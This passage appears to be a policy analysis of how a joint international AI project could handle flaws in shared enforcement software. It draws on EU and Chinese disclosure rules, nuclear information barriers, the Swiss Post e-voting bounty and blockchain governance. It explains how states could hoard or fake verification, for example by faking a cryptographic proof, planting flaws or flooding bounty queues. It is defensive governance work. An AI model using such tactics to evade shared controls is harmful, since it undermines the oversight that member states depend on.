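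The legislators kept the 24-hour deadline and did not add the ban. They did let the national team delay forwarding a report for good security reasons, but only for as long as strictly necessary. In exceptional cases ENISA also gets only an outline at first, for instance if the manufacturer warns that spreading the details would create an imminent high risk. These safeguards limit how many people know about a dangerous flaw, but they depend on the judgement of the first national team, which already has the report. If that team works closely with its country's spies, as Britain's NCSC does within GCHQ, a delay could even prolong its government's advantage from knowing first.

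Limiting the duty to exploited flaws is a stronger protection, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw in the database. But it would not prevent hoarding, because a member of a joint AI project that had found a flaw and not yet used it would have nothing to report under a rule like Article 14. To cover such flaws, the duty would have to begin at discovery, as China's does, and the project would then need better control over the reports than China or the EU has.

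### Who should receive a report in a joint project

The simplest arrangement is to send every report in full to all the members at the same moment. No member then gets a head start from the reporting system, and each can check that the engineers are working on the right problem. Nobody can withhold a report, as the first European team could. But all nine founders in Forethought's draft would know about the unpatched flaw, and those with better AI models could exploit it sooner. A leak would also be more likely. If each government had a 3% chance of leaking a given report, there would be a 24% chance that at least one of the nine would leak it.

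A small technical secretariat could receive the reports instead and write the patch before telling the members how the flaw works. The members still have to see the patch before they sign it, so this shortens the dangerous period but does not eliminate it. Suppose the patch takes ten days to write and the members take five days to review it. If everyone gets the report at once, nine governments know about an open flaw for 15 days. With a secretariat, they know about it for five days, and a pause during the review could remove most of the remaining risk.

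The danger is that the secretariat's staff might be loyal to their own countries. An engineer on loan from a national agency might immediately tell that agency about a flaw, leaving the other members worse off than if everyone had known. The secretariat would also hold the kind of central store that Cary and Del Rosso expect foreign spies to target. The project could have engineers from rival members handle each report together, keep the reports on machines with no outside connection, and bar staff from returning to intelligence work for some years. None of these measures would stop someone from remembering a flaw and describing it to an outsider.

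A sealed commitment deals with a different problem, which is proving when somebody knew. The finder writes a report m, adds a long random number r, computes the hash of the two together and sends only that hash to the other members:

c = H(r, m)

Each member signs and dates the hash, so the record does not depend on any one clock. The hash reveals nothing useful about the flaw, because the random number prevents a rival from hashing its own guesses and looking for a match. When the finder later hands over r and m, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the report has not changed since the members dated the hash.

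A sealed commitment proves that the finder knew about the flaw by a certain date, but not that it had only just found it. A state could hoard a flaw for two years, then seal it and claim to have just discovered it, or it could go on hoarding and send nothing. The flaw also stays unpatched while the commitment is sealed, and the other states cannot tell whether the commitment contains a serious flaw, a trivial one or nonsense.

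Commitments would be more useful for checking the secretariat. A finder could send its full report to the secretariat and the report's hash to every member on the same day. The members would know that a report existed and could demand to see it by a deadline. If the secretariat took three months over a repair, or claimed that the report had arrived late, the dated hash would expose this. The hash would not reveal whether the secretariat had quietly told one member early. Commitments could also settle disputes between finders. If a member reported a flaw a week after another member did, an earlier sealed hash would prove that it had found the flaw itself rather than through a leak.

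Members who see a hash can't read the report behind it, but they can infer that someone has probably found something, and they may start searching for it. The project could prevent this inference by having every member send one hash a week, usually of a blank report, and reveal all the reports after a year. Revealing all of them would also stop a member from submitting hashes of a hundred guesses and later revealing only the correct one.

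The best arrangement is probably a combination. The finder would send the full report to the secretariat and a sealed hash to everyone. The secretariat would immediately tell all members, in the same words and at the same moment, how serious the flaw was and whether to pause the system. It would release the details with the patch or after a fixed number of days, whichever came first. Without the deadline, the secretariat could keep a flaw secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair.

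National law could still undo the arrangement. Two of the nine founders, Germany and the Netherlands, are in the EU. Article 14 probably would not cover software the project wrote for its own use, but it could well cover commercial chips and firmware the project bought. If someone exploited a flaw in one of those, the manufacturer would have to warn European authorities within 24 hours, and governments outside the project might learn of the flaw before some founders did.

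China's rules would cause more trouble if China joined a similar project. They allow a Chinese researcher to report an unpublished flaw abroad only to the product's maker, so the researcher could report to the project only if it legally counted as the maker of its own software. But a maker covered by the rules must tell MIIT within two days. China would then receive every report almost immediately, regardless of the treaty's provisions on secretariats and sealed hashes, unless China exempted the project from its own law.

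## Inspection equipment that nuclear rivals must both trust

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent for equipment that states must both rely on despite distrusting each other. Suppose one state promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead and another sends inspectors to watch. The inspectors can't look inside the warhead, because its design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others build weapons. They need a device that measures the radiation coming through a sealed container and reveals only whether the contents match the owner's declaration, with a green light if they do and a red light if they don't. Engineers call such a device an information barrier.

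Researchers have worked on information barriers for more than thirty years. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated one that a host would allow near a warhead and an inspector would trust.

### Two checks on one device

The state that owns the warhead, the host, has to be sure that the device leaks no secrets, a check engineers call certification. The inspectors have to be confident that the light reflects what is in the container, a check called authentication. Either check is fairly easy alone. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that the two conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. A host that examined it last could add a hidden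 switch that turns the light green on command, and an inspector who did so could add a hidden recorder.

The host usually has the advantage. Glaser points out in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that if you own the weapon, build the machine and control the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

Both sides therefore have reason to look for flaws. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, expects every party to an agreement to carry out its own vulnerability assessment. What a state does with a flaw is likely to depend on whom the flaw hurts:

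| Flaw | If the host finds it | If the inspector finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The device leaks measurements | Reports it, to protect its secrets | May keep it, to learn about the warhead |
| The device can show a false green light | May keep it, to hide cheating | Reports it, so that it can believe the results |

For each kind of flaw, at least one party looking for it wants it repaired. This is less true when states take turns inspecting each other. MacArthur and colleagues hope that a host will behave better if it knows it will soon be the inspector. But a state that secretly knows how to fake a green light can use the trick at home and watch for it when inspecting others. Members of a joint AI project would always be in that position, because the same software would both restrain and protect them.

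MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both sides are committed to the agreement and don't consider other cases. That is a large assumption, since a state that hoards a flaw is at best partly committed.

### Choosing one copy from several

In this procedure, the two sides first design the equipment together. Either side can veto the design, and neither may include a part that the other doesn't fully understand. The host then certifies several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the inspection and take one or more others home to test however they like. The remaining copies are stored as spares under both sides' seals. The two sides test the chosen copy together before using it.

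The host can't predict which copies the inspectors will take home, so altering any of them is risky. Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspectors use one and take two home. If their laboratory always recognises an altered copy, the host faces these odds:

| Copies the host alters | Inspectors use an altered copy and find nothing wrong | Laboratory finds an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
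| 3 | 18% | 53% |
| 5 | 14% | 78% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

The host is most likely to succeed if it alters three copies, but it is then three times as likely to be exposed as to succeed. If the inspectors take four copies home, the host's best chance of success falls to 11%.

Choosing copies at random for laboratory inspection protects against changes to particular copies, but not against a flaw in the agreed design. Every copy would contain the flaw, and the laboratory would still find that its copies match the drawings. Attestation and reproducible builds have the same limit for software.

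Tolk warns that testing the device's performance won't reveal a hidden switch, because the device works correctly until someone triggers the switch. A realistic test also requires kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium in the host's building, where it is hard to keep the host from knowing which sample is in the machine. Laboratories often destroy the copies they examine, and inspectors can't take away any copy that has measured a real warhead.

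### What Britain and Norway learned

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to design an information barrier, the first time a nuclear-armed state had worked in this field with a state without nuclear weapons. Their device combined a radiation detector with an electronic unit made from ordinary commercial parts. It showed its result as a light, then immediately deleted its data. Each country built a prototype from the joint design. The host could replace any module at the inspectors' request, so that they could check the one it removed. After an inspection they could check every module except the one that had processed the data, because it had handled secrets. That module would probably also be the easiest place to hide a way of faking a green light.

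The two countries tried the device in June 2009 and swapped roles for the exercise. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played the inspecting state, "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The device gave a green light all four times the teams used it.

The exercise was a weak test of authentication, though. Norway and the United Kingdom explain in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) that Torland supplied all the equipment inside the dismantlement area, its staff took the measurements, and the inspectors didn't authenticate any of the equipment. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered the host's staff and could take measurements unsupervised. Both teams still reported high confidence, despite what the two governments called "obvious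 weaknesses".

Some of that confidence may have come from goodwill, since the teams grew friendlier as they worked. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a later paper by the two governments, distinguishes confidence from goodwill. A state can trust its partner's intentions and still have little confidence in its own ability to detect cheating.

The 2009 teams also identified several moments when the host could have diverted material or faked a reading. They doubted that a real host would take the risk, because it couldn't have foreseen these chances and was unlikely to get them again. That reasoning doesn't apply to shared software, because a state with the source code can find its opportunity in advance, practise on its own copy and use the same exploit repeatedly.

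Britain hosted another exercise at its Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, with orders to put security first. A presentation by the UK government (2012) shows that the host again supplied and operated the equipment, but agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection. The Norwegian inspectors received no building plans and couldn't learn how the weapon container was made, so they couldn't judge how someone might defeat the seals or the detector. They left without a suitable plan for using them. A joint AI project could have the same problem if members shared the code but the host country kept details of its data centres secret.

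By 2015 the device could check whether a plutonium sample was of weapons grade, at least in a laboratory. The engineers had written its software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly language, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Assembly language corresponds closely to the instructions that the processor runs, but Ada has to be translated by a compiler, and a corrupted compiler can insert a flaw that appears nowhere in the source code. Tolk advised buying compilers anonymously so that a rival couldn't supply a doctored one.

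Norway and Britain still described the device as a research tool. Norway's radiation safety authority, DSA (2024), reports that the country has since joined three others in further work on verifying disarmament, including an exercise at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

### A processor with 4,237 transistors

Designers of information barriers have long praised simplicity, but few have built simple systems. One American system ran Windows XP, which turned out years later to contain the flaw that the EternalBlue exploit uses. Kütt and Glaser's earlier prototype ran Linux on a modern board whose design was partly proprietary.

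The next prototype used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. The inspection program takes up about 4,000 bytes, roughly the number of characters on two printed pages.

The device compares each item with a template, which is a reading from a reference warhead that the inspectors trust. They might choose that warhead at random from those mounted on missiles. The program sorts the radiation into 12 energy bands and calculates how far the two readings differ:

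χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the count in band i for the inspected item, and Tᵢ is the count for the template. A low total means a match. Kütt and Glaser took 150 readings of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the results fell into two clearly separate groups. Each reading took two or three minutes.

Kütt and Glaser give two reasons to trust 1970s hardware such as the 6502 processor. A slow chip with little memory has hardly any room for hidden functions, and a manufacturer at that time could not plausibly have planted a weakness to defeat a device that nobody had yet designed. The 6502 is also unusually well understood, because enthusiasts have photographed it and reconstructed its entire circuit. Inspectors might be able to compare a chip with that circuit using an X-ray microscope. Kütt and Glaser also considered storing the program on punched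 cards so that people could see it.

The prototype still relies on some newer parts, including a commercial high-voltage unit. Simple hardware also doesn't prevent the two states from choosing a bad rule. They have to agree on how large χ² may be before the light turns red, and if they set the limit too high, even a machine that no one has tampered with will accept the wrong object.

Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser (2021), in *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*, argue for a common set of open hardware and software that many people would test intensively. This should uncover more flaws than testing a separate device for each project. But any flaw the testers missed would be present in every inspection system built from the set.

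### How the IAEA tests seals and cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It already uses seals, cameras and detectors on a large scale, and it reports that its inspectors verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. The inspecting side usually designs and authenticates this equipment, and the host can then certify it.

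A new device must pass a vulnerability assessment before inspectors can use it. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) warns that a failure late in development can waste years of work or end the project. It recommends putting assessors on the design team from the start, as a Moscow institute suggested in 1998, and describes an improved adhesive seal that the IAEA obtained this way. Involving assessors early costs more and delays deployment. They may also be slower to reject a device they helped design, so a joint AI project would need a second group of assessors who had no part in the design.

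Much of the expertise comes from member states. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* lists 22 national support programmes, which supply money, staff, laboratories and equipment. Britain's programme contributed more than £5 million to over 35 tasks between 2021 and 2024, according to the UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards 2021-2024*. In one project, Brookhaven, an American laboratory, would help the IAEA test a radar sensor that detects intruders. If the sensor worked and passed a vulnerability review, Brookhaven would build the test system.

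A national laboratory that assesses inspection equipment for the IAEA may learn of a weakness before most other member states do. The IAEA does not routinely publish these findings, because the details could help a state cheat, but the laboratory could still tell its own government.

The arrangement seems tolerable partly because the United States and Britain, which test the equipment, mostly want the seals on other countries' reactors to hold. Both have nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't subject them to the inspections it requires of other members. An inspected state has more reason to hoard a flaw, and some inspected states, including Argentina and Germany, also run support programmes. In Forethought's project, the United States would probably be the best at finding flaws and would also be the member that the others most needed the software to restrain. Relying on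 US laboratories as the IAEA does would therefore be much riskier.

When the IAEA shares equipment with another inspectorate, such as the European Union's Euratom, one flaw can mislead both. The IAEA sometimes approves equipment in stages. With the EU's research centre, it developed a laser system that detects movement around sealed areas and suits joint use. The system had provisional approval at an Argentine reactor while tests continued in Belgium and Germany. Provisional approval could also suit AI software, if members first ran each new release on machines that held no important model weights.

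Public records do not appear to show how long it took to repair any specific weakness in an IAEA seal or camera. But even ordinary development is slow. The IAEA received a scanner for nuclear waste in 2016–2017, and its 2022–2023 programme still listed the scanner as needing improvements and approval. Under the same programme, the IAEA was drafting requirements for a camera system that would not replace the current one until after 2028.

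The best-documented repair, from the British–Norwegian project, was made to improve accuracy, not security. After tests on plutonium in autumn 2012, the engineers changed the device's analysis, and they tested the new version in 2014.

### What carries over to AI software

If a joint AI project examined software as slowly as rivals have examined nuclear inspection equipment, it could not finish with one release before the next was due. Updates to enforcement software might come every three months, and an urgent repair would have to come much sooner. The software would also have to manage keys, classify workloads and keep logs, whereas an information barrier checks one property of one container. The two cases differ less in the number of devices, since the IAEA checks many seals.

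Experts disagree about how much the nuclear precedent helps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and argues that careful preparation could make AI agreements about as easy to verify as nuclear ones. This record is encouraging, but it would not include cases where someone exploited a secret flaw without being detected. The known failures of earlier, weaker systems mostly involved secret facilities that inspectors never visited, so they reveal little about how well the equipment resisted attack.

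*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is more cautious. Some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equally vulnerable, whereas a state that expects a lasting lead in AI may see no reason for restraint. Daley also warns that closer monitoring reveals more secrets, so states restrict access, which leaves more doubt about their compliance.

Kütt and Glaser's approach could still work for the most sensitive part of the system. Members could run the code that counts signatures on a separate, very simple processor and keep that code short enough for every delegation to read in full. Checking signatures might then take minutes, but that would hardly matter for a decision governments make a few times a year. The approach would not work for software that has to inspect an AI chip's traffic at full speed, and much of the system would therefore remain complicated.

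Random selection would also help inspectors check the chips themselves. Suppose a state needs 10,000 altered chips for a secret project and hides them in a joint fleet of four million. Inspectors who took 1,200 chips at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Even if they destroyed all 1,200, replacing them at about $30,000 each would cost only $36 million. The method depends on the state offering all its chips for selection, and on the laboratory recognising an altered one.

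The members could have the software tested by a version of the jointly trusted panel that Daley proposes for AI agreements. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. This could reassure governments without showing everyone how to attack the software. But an expert on the panel, like someone working in a secretariat, might still tell a government about a flaw.

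The sealed spares in MacArthur and colleagues' procedure suggest a way to speed up repairs. A separate team could write a second version of the critical code, which all the members could review in advance and store. If someone reported a flaw in the version in use, the members could switch to the spare without rushing to review new code. Only one version would run at a time, which would avoid the lock-ups that can occur when redundant processors from rival blocs disagree.

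The spare would need updating whenever the rules changed, and it would share any mistake in the specification. The members would also have to agree on when to switch. A state that had secretly found a flaw in the spare would have a good reason to report a flaw in the original, since that could prompt the switch.

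## Paying outsiders to find flaws, and the Swiss Post voting system

A hoarded flaw loses its value once someone else reports it, so a joint project could benefit from a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay people outside the member governments for finding flaws in its code. Most bounties cover ordinary commercial products, but Swiss Post runs one for electronic voting, where every party in an election has to trust the same software and any of them might gain from a flaw.

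Switzerland's cantons, which organise its votes, began trying out internet voting in 2004. Swiss Post tested a version in 2019 that splits the work among several servers, so that none can change the result unnoticed as long as at least one follows the protocol. A six-of-nine rule for model weights has a similar aim. But the cantons share a government and courts, and Swiss Post can repair its software without a rival's signature.

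### The test that missed the serious flaws

Swiss Post published the new version's source code on 7 February 2019 and let anyone attack a copy of the system from 25 February to 24 March. It offered between CHF 100 and CHF 50,000 for a useful report, up to a total of CHF 150,000. The largest prizes, of at least CHF 30,000, were for changing votes without voters or auditors noticing, according to iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system*. The rules barred participants from attacking the cantons, the printers of the voting cards or voters' computers, and from tricking staff or flooding the servers with traffic.

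*Vote électronique* (2019), the final report from Switzerland's Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei), gives the results. Of the 3,186 people who registered, 822 collected voting cards and 80 sent in a total of 173 reports. The organisers confirmed 16, all of them minor departures from good practice, and Swiss Post paid CHF 2,000 in total for them. Nobody broke into the system, changed a vote or discovered how someone had voted.

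Meanwhile, researchers reading the published code found three serious flaws. These did not count towards the test because the researchers had not used them to attack the running system. SCRT, the company that handled the reports, acknowledged in PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* that participants had no direct access to the back end and so had little chance to test attacks there. Yet the system's mathematical proofs are supposed to catch cheating by the people who run the back end. In a joint AI project, too, the most dangerous attackers would be members with their own machines and copies of the code, and a contest for outside intruders would hardly test what they could do.

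### How one server could fake its proof

To keep votes secret, the servers shuffle them before decryption. Each server changes the order of the encrypted votes and re-encrypts them, so nobody can match what comes out with what went in. It must then prove it has not replaced any votes.

The proof uses commitments. Like the sealed hashes that could date a vulnerability report, a commitment fixes a value without revealing it. In simplified form, a server commits to a value a by choosing a random number r and publishing

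C = Hʳ × Gᵃ

where H and G are public numbers. If nobody knows how H and G are related, the server cannot find a different a that fits the same C. But suppose it knows that G = H³. Then C is H raised to the power r + 3a, and the pair r = 10, a = 2 gives the same C as r = 4, a = 4. The server can commit to 2 and later claim that it committed to 4.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that a flaw in Swiss Post's code could let a server operator replace votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. Each server generated its own public numbers by a method that briefly gave it the secret relation between them. An operator who kept that secret could use it to cheat, and nobody could check that the server had erased it. The remedy was to derive the numbers by a public procedure that anyone can repeat.

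Scytl, which supplied the software, had a formal proof that the system was secure, but the proof assumed that the shuffle worked. Efforts to rid AI chips of exploitable bugs through formal verification could fail in the same way. Lewis and colleagues found no evidence either way on whether the flaw was deliberate, but pointed out that a saboteur would do best to choose a flaw that looked like an accident. Members of a joint project could therefore have the same doubt about any serious bug in a part that one of them had written.

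Two other researchers, Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni, found the same flaw independently. The code had been public for 33 days when Lewis and colleagues published their paper. A government that found the flaw on the first day could have kept it secret for only about a month.

### What the terms allowed, and what the authorities did

Anyone who wanted official access to the code had to promise not to publish a flaw until 45 days after the last communication about it with the code's owners, so each new message could restart the 45 days. Lewis and colleagues never enrolled in the test. They worked from an unofficial copy and agreed a publication schedule with Swiss Post and the Chancellery.

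Swiss law gave everyone the right to examine the code and publish studies of it. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues credit that law with the discoveries and argue that without such legal support, the only people with an incentive to look for flaws are "those who would seek to exploit them silently". That is a little too strong, because a bounty can also give honest people an incentive, but restrictive terms do tend to drive away researchers who want to publish.

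The Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) called the shuffle flaw significant and urged Swiss Post to guard against such errors. Another of the three flaws also affected the older system that four cantons were already using. That flaw could have let someone cast invalid votes, though Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) said that decrypting the ballot box would have revealed them. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the vote on 19 May and did not offer it for the federal elections in October.

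This was the kind of pause that matters for a joint AI project, and it was easy because the Swiss could still vote on paper. New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, had fewer options. It used software from the same supplier, and Lewis reports in *Evoting security research* that it had to install an emergency patch during an election.

### The permanent bounty

The Chancellery's final report concluded that the most valuable findings had come from the source code, and recommended considering rewards for such findings in future. Swiss Post began publishing a redesigned system in 2021 and now runs a permanent bounty that covers the code, the specification and the cryptographic design. Researchers can run the whole system on their own computers. The ordinance that the Federal Chancellery (2022) issued for a new round of trials also requires cantons to ensure suitable payment for security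 suggestions.

Swiss Post's top reward is €230,000, for finding a way to manipulate votes or results without anyone noticing. It pays only the first person to report a flaw and requires a report as soon as possible after discovery. It does not pay for attacks that work only if all four servers that check one another are compromised, because it does not claim that the system can withstand that. A joint project could limit its bounty in the same way. Under a six-of-nine rule, an attack that needed six founders would be outside the bounty, while one that needed only five would earn the top reward.

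Swiss Post's *Continuous improvement of the e-voting system* lists six findings of high severity between 2021 and 2024:

| Problem | Reported | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Servers did not check whether they had already decrypted a ballot box, which put secrecy at risk | June 2021 | €40,000 |
| Malware on a data carrier could reach an offline computer | September 2021 | €15,000 |
| A server could carry out the same cryptographic command twice | August 2023 | €10,000 |
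| A file name could trigger commands in the software for printing voting cards | December 2024 | €8,000 |
| An intruder could get help in guessing voters' secret codes | February 2021 | €7,500 |
| Servers could accept a forged public key | October 2021 | None |

The last finding earned no reward because it came from a review the government had commissioned from Teague, Pereira and Haines, who had exposed the flaws in 2019. Paying them to study the system was probably better than hoping they would enter a contest.

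*Ensuring greater security* (Dauner, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Swiss Post had paid about €246,000 in total and nobody had reported a critical flaw. Swiss Post still holds a public attack test every summer. In 2026 it switched off some outer defences for 20 selected testers so they could examine the system more deeply. That test produced 85 reports and six confirmed findings, and Swiss Post paid about CHF 38,000, according to *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026). The one high-severity finding could have made the voting server unavailable but did not threaten the votes.

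This is an encouraging record for a modest price, but an unclaimed top prize is weak evidence of safety. There may be no critical flaw, there may be one that nobody has found, or someone may have found one and kept it secret.

### What a bounty does to a government that hoards

A government that values a flaw at hundreds of millions of dollars will not report it for a €230,000 bounty. The bounty can still hurt that government by giving other people a reason to find and report the same flaw.

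Suppose a secret flaw is worth $50 million a year to the state that holds it while it stays open. If someone else has a 10% chance of reporting it each year, it will last ten years on average. The table shows what happens if a $1 million bounty attracts more searchers and raises that chance. All the figures are invented.

| Yearly chance that someone else reports the flaw | Average life | Expected value to the holder | Chance that it is still open after three years |
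|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no bounty) | 10 years | $500 million | 73% |
| 30% | 3.3 years | $167 million | 34% |
| 60% | 1.7 years | $83 million | 6% |

In the second row, the bounty lowers the holder's expected value by $333 million, although the project pays only $1 million, and only if someone reports the flaw. A bounty therefore makes hoarding less useful, but even in the third row the holder still does better by keeping the secret. A bounty could also tempt a state to use a flaw sooner, before someone else reports it.

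It is hard to know how much a given reward raises the chance that someone will report a flaw. The Chancellery suspected that publicity about the 2019 test had drawn more people to study the code, although the prizes did not cover what they found. Lewis and colleagues passed up any reward. Open code and permission to publish may matter as much as money, at least for academics.

A contest in 2026 showed how quickly a held flaw can become worthless. *Patch the Planet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a flaw that OpenAI's researchers found in the Firefox browser with an AI model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched it two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew. Contestants have to keep their flaws secret until the contest, so they hoard vulnerabilities on a small scale. OpenAI does not say how many of the five teams had been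 relying on that flaw.

### Brokers, insiders and the law

Money matters more to individuals than to governments, but a bounty for individuals has to compete with brokers, who buy exploits and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for phone exploits, and in 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for an exploit that breaks into iPhones. Few sellers are likely to get these advertised maximums. Exploits for a joint project's software would have fewer buyers than phone exploits, but the likely buyers would be states with a great deal at stake.

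The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* argues that it is not a problem if someone passes a flaw to an attacker, as long as the organisers also hear of it and fix it. That may be reasonable for voting software, which runs only a few times a year. But in an AI project, the attacker could copy the model weights before the flaw was fixed. Someone who had sold a flaw would also usually have little reason to report it to the organisers, since a patch would anger the buyer.

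Insiders may know about flaws that their government is hoarding. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker, which had promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A well-funded bounty would let such a person sell instead to a buyer who repairs the flaw. If 30 officials know a secret and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it anonymously, there is about a 26% chance each year that at least one will. That alone would bring the hoarding state close to the second row of the table.

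A large bounty also tempts the project's own engineers to plant a flaw and have a friend report it. Before paying, the project would have to investigate when each flaw entered the code and who wrote it. It might also hold back part of the money for a year.

Paying outsiders to find flaws doesn't work if reporting them is a crime. Swiss Post treats research that follows its rules as authorised access under the Swiss Penal Code, and promises to tell the authorities so if a third party takes legal action against the researcher. But it cannot bind prosecutors abroad. In a joint project, someone in Seoul might test a server in Texas and send the report to an office in The Hague. Each member state would need to protect that person from legal action under its own laws on hacking, copyright, exports and state secrets.

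State secrets would be the hardest part, because governments are unlikely to protect an intelligence officer who reveals a classified exploit. The treaty could instead forbid members to classify flaws in the shared software. A member might break that promise too, but then it could less easily prosecute the officer without admitting that it had hoarded a flaw.

Suppliers would also need a way to receive reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that 36% of 264 AI companies had no channel for them.

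### Paying intelligence agencies to attack

Proposals for AI agreements include bounties and more organised attacks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, share Petrie and Aarne's worry that states could hide backdoors in tools they develop together, and they also suggest open development with significant bounties.

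Aarne and Petrie, discussing how to oversee the production of flexHEG chips, argue that open code would give attackers little help, because the main attackers would be the participating states, which would know how the system worked anyway. Secrecy would mostly keep out independent reviewers. This argument is good when a project's members already share the code, but weaker if capable states outside the project also want to attack it.

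Aarne and Petrie would give researchers randomly chosen chips to attack. They also propose regular exercises in which selected groups, including intelligence agencies, try to compromise the production process and earn a reward if they succeed. Intelligence agencies have the skill to find flaws, but they are also the most likely to hoard them. Aarne and Petrie would themselves screen factory staff for connections to these agencies. An agency could report several minor flaws, collect its reward and keep the most serious flaw secret.

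One response is to plant flaws and see whether the agencies report them. A small independent team would add flaws to a new release before anyone else saw it, send every member a hash of the list, and remove the flaws before the release went live. Suppose an agency finds eight serious flaws, six planted and two real, and cannot tell them apart. If it withholds one, there is a 75% chance that the flaw is planted and will soon be removed. To be certain of keeping both real flaws secret, it would have to withhold all eight, and its poor result would then look suspicious beside those of other teams.

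But an agency that keeps only one flaw secret would probably go undetected, because its score would fall only from eight to seven and every team misses something. The method also works only for new code, because the agency would know that a flaw already present in the previous release had not been planted. The members would also need time to check the cleaned version again before signing it.

Rival teams are another safeguard. If agencies from states that distrust each other search the same code, a flaw that one keeps may turn up in the other's report. Their results also allow an estimate of how many flaws exist. If team A reports A flaws, team B reports B, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total N is

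N = A × B / m

With 20 flaws reported by the first team, 15 by the second and 10 by both, N is 30. The teams have reported 25 different flaws, so about five remain.

Now suppose the first team secretly keeps five flaws that the second has not found. It reports 15, the overlap is still 10, and the estimate falls to between 22 and 23. The teams have reported 20 different flaws, so two or three seem to remain when the true number is ten. Hoarding the flaws that are hardest to find therefore makes the software more dangerous while making it look safer, so the members should treat the estimate as a minimum.

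The third reply is to pay only the first team to report a flaw, as Swiss Post does. This discourages waiting when a rival is likely to find the same flaw soon. It does little when only one agency can find the flaw, and those flaws are the best to hoard. A government may care little about the money, so the project might offer the first team extra computing time instead. The project should probably still pay something for duplicate reports, because they show how easily others find the same flaws.

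Together these measures would make it riskier to hoard ordinary flaws, but none would reliably expose an agency that kept a single exceptional one. The exercises still seem worth holding, because an agency that reports nine flaws and hides a tenth has removed nine that somebody else could have used.

### Floods of AI reports

Anyone can submit a report for a bounty, and AI has made plausible reports very easy to write. In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program cURL, wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports to the project described real vulnerabilities, and that about 20% looked like worthless AI output. cURL stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. In March the company HackerOne paused new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software.

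Swiss Post's numbers show a similar strain. *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists 103 reports in three months. Swiss Post accepted five, rejected 84 and was still reviewing the rest. It did not attribute the rise to AI, and its annual attack test, held in the same quarter, may explain part of it.

A member of a joint project that wanted to keep an exploit working could send in 1,000 plausible false reports under invented names, and a genuine report of the flaw it relies on might wait in the queue behind them. If each false report took two hours to dismiss, the 1,000 would occupy one engineer for about a year. Requiring a working demonstration on a test copy would filter out most of them automatically. A refundable deposit would also help, though it could deter honest people with little money.

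AI can also do some of the searching that bounties pay for. In Patch the Planet, which began in June 2026, OpenAI supplies models and the security company Trail of Bits supplies engineers to audit open-source projects, including cURL. The engineers check each finding by hand before passing it on, because the models still produce many false alarms. They had already identified hundreds of problems across 19 projects but merged only dozens of patches, so repair was lagging behind discovery even where no government had to sign anything.

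A funded audit does not depend on whether a prize attracts anyone, and it can start before a release goes live. OpenAI also reported five exploitable flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, three of which were found and fixed within days of entering the code. A flaw that survives for only a few days is hardly worth hoarding, but the auditor learns of every flaw first. If the auditor were an American company, the other founders would want their own engineers present, and perhaps a second audit with a different company's model.

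## Urgent changes that need many keys, in Compound and Arbitrum

Once the members of a joint project learn of a flaw, they have to agree on a repair, perhaps within hours. The best public record of such decisions comes from blockchains. A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, and it can run programs called smart contracts that hold money and pay it out automatically. For many of these programs, no single person or company can change the code. People who hold the project's tokens vote on changes as a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), and anyone can look up the code, the votes and the dates.

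In 2021 the lending service Compound had to put even an urgent repair through a slow public vote. Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions on top of the Ethereum blockchain, lets any nine of 12 elected people acting together change its code immediately.

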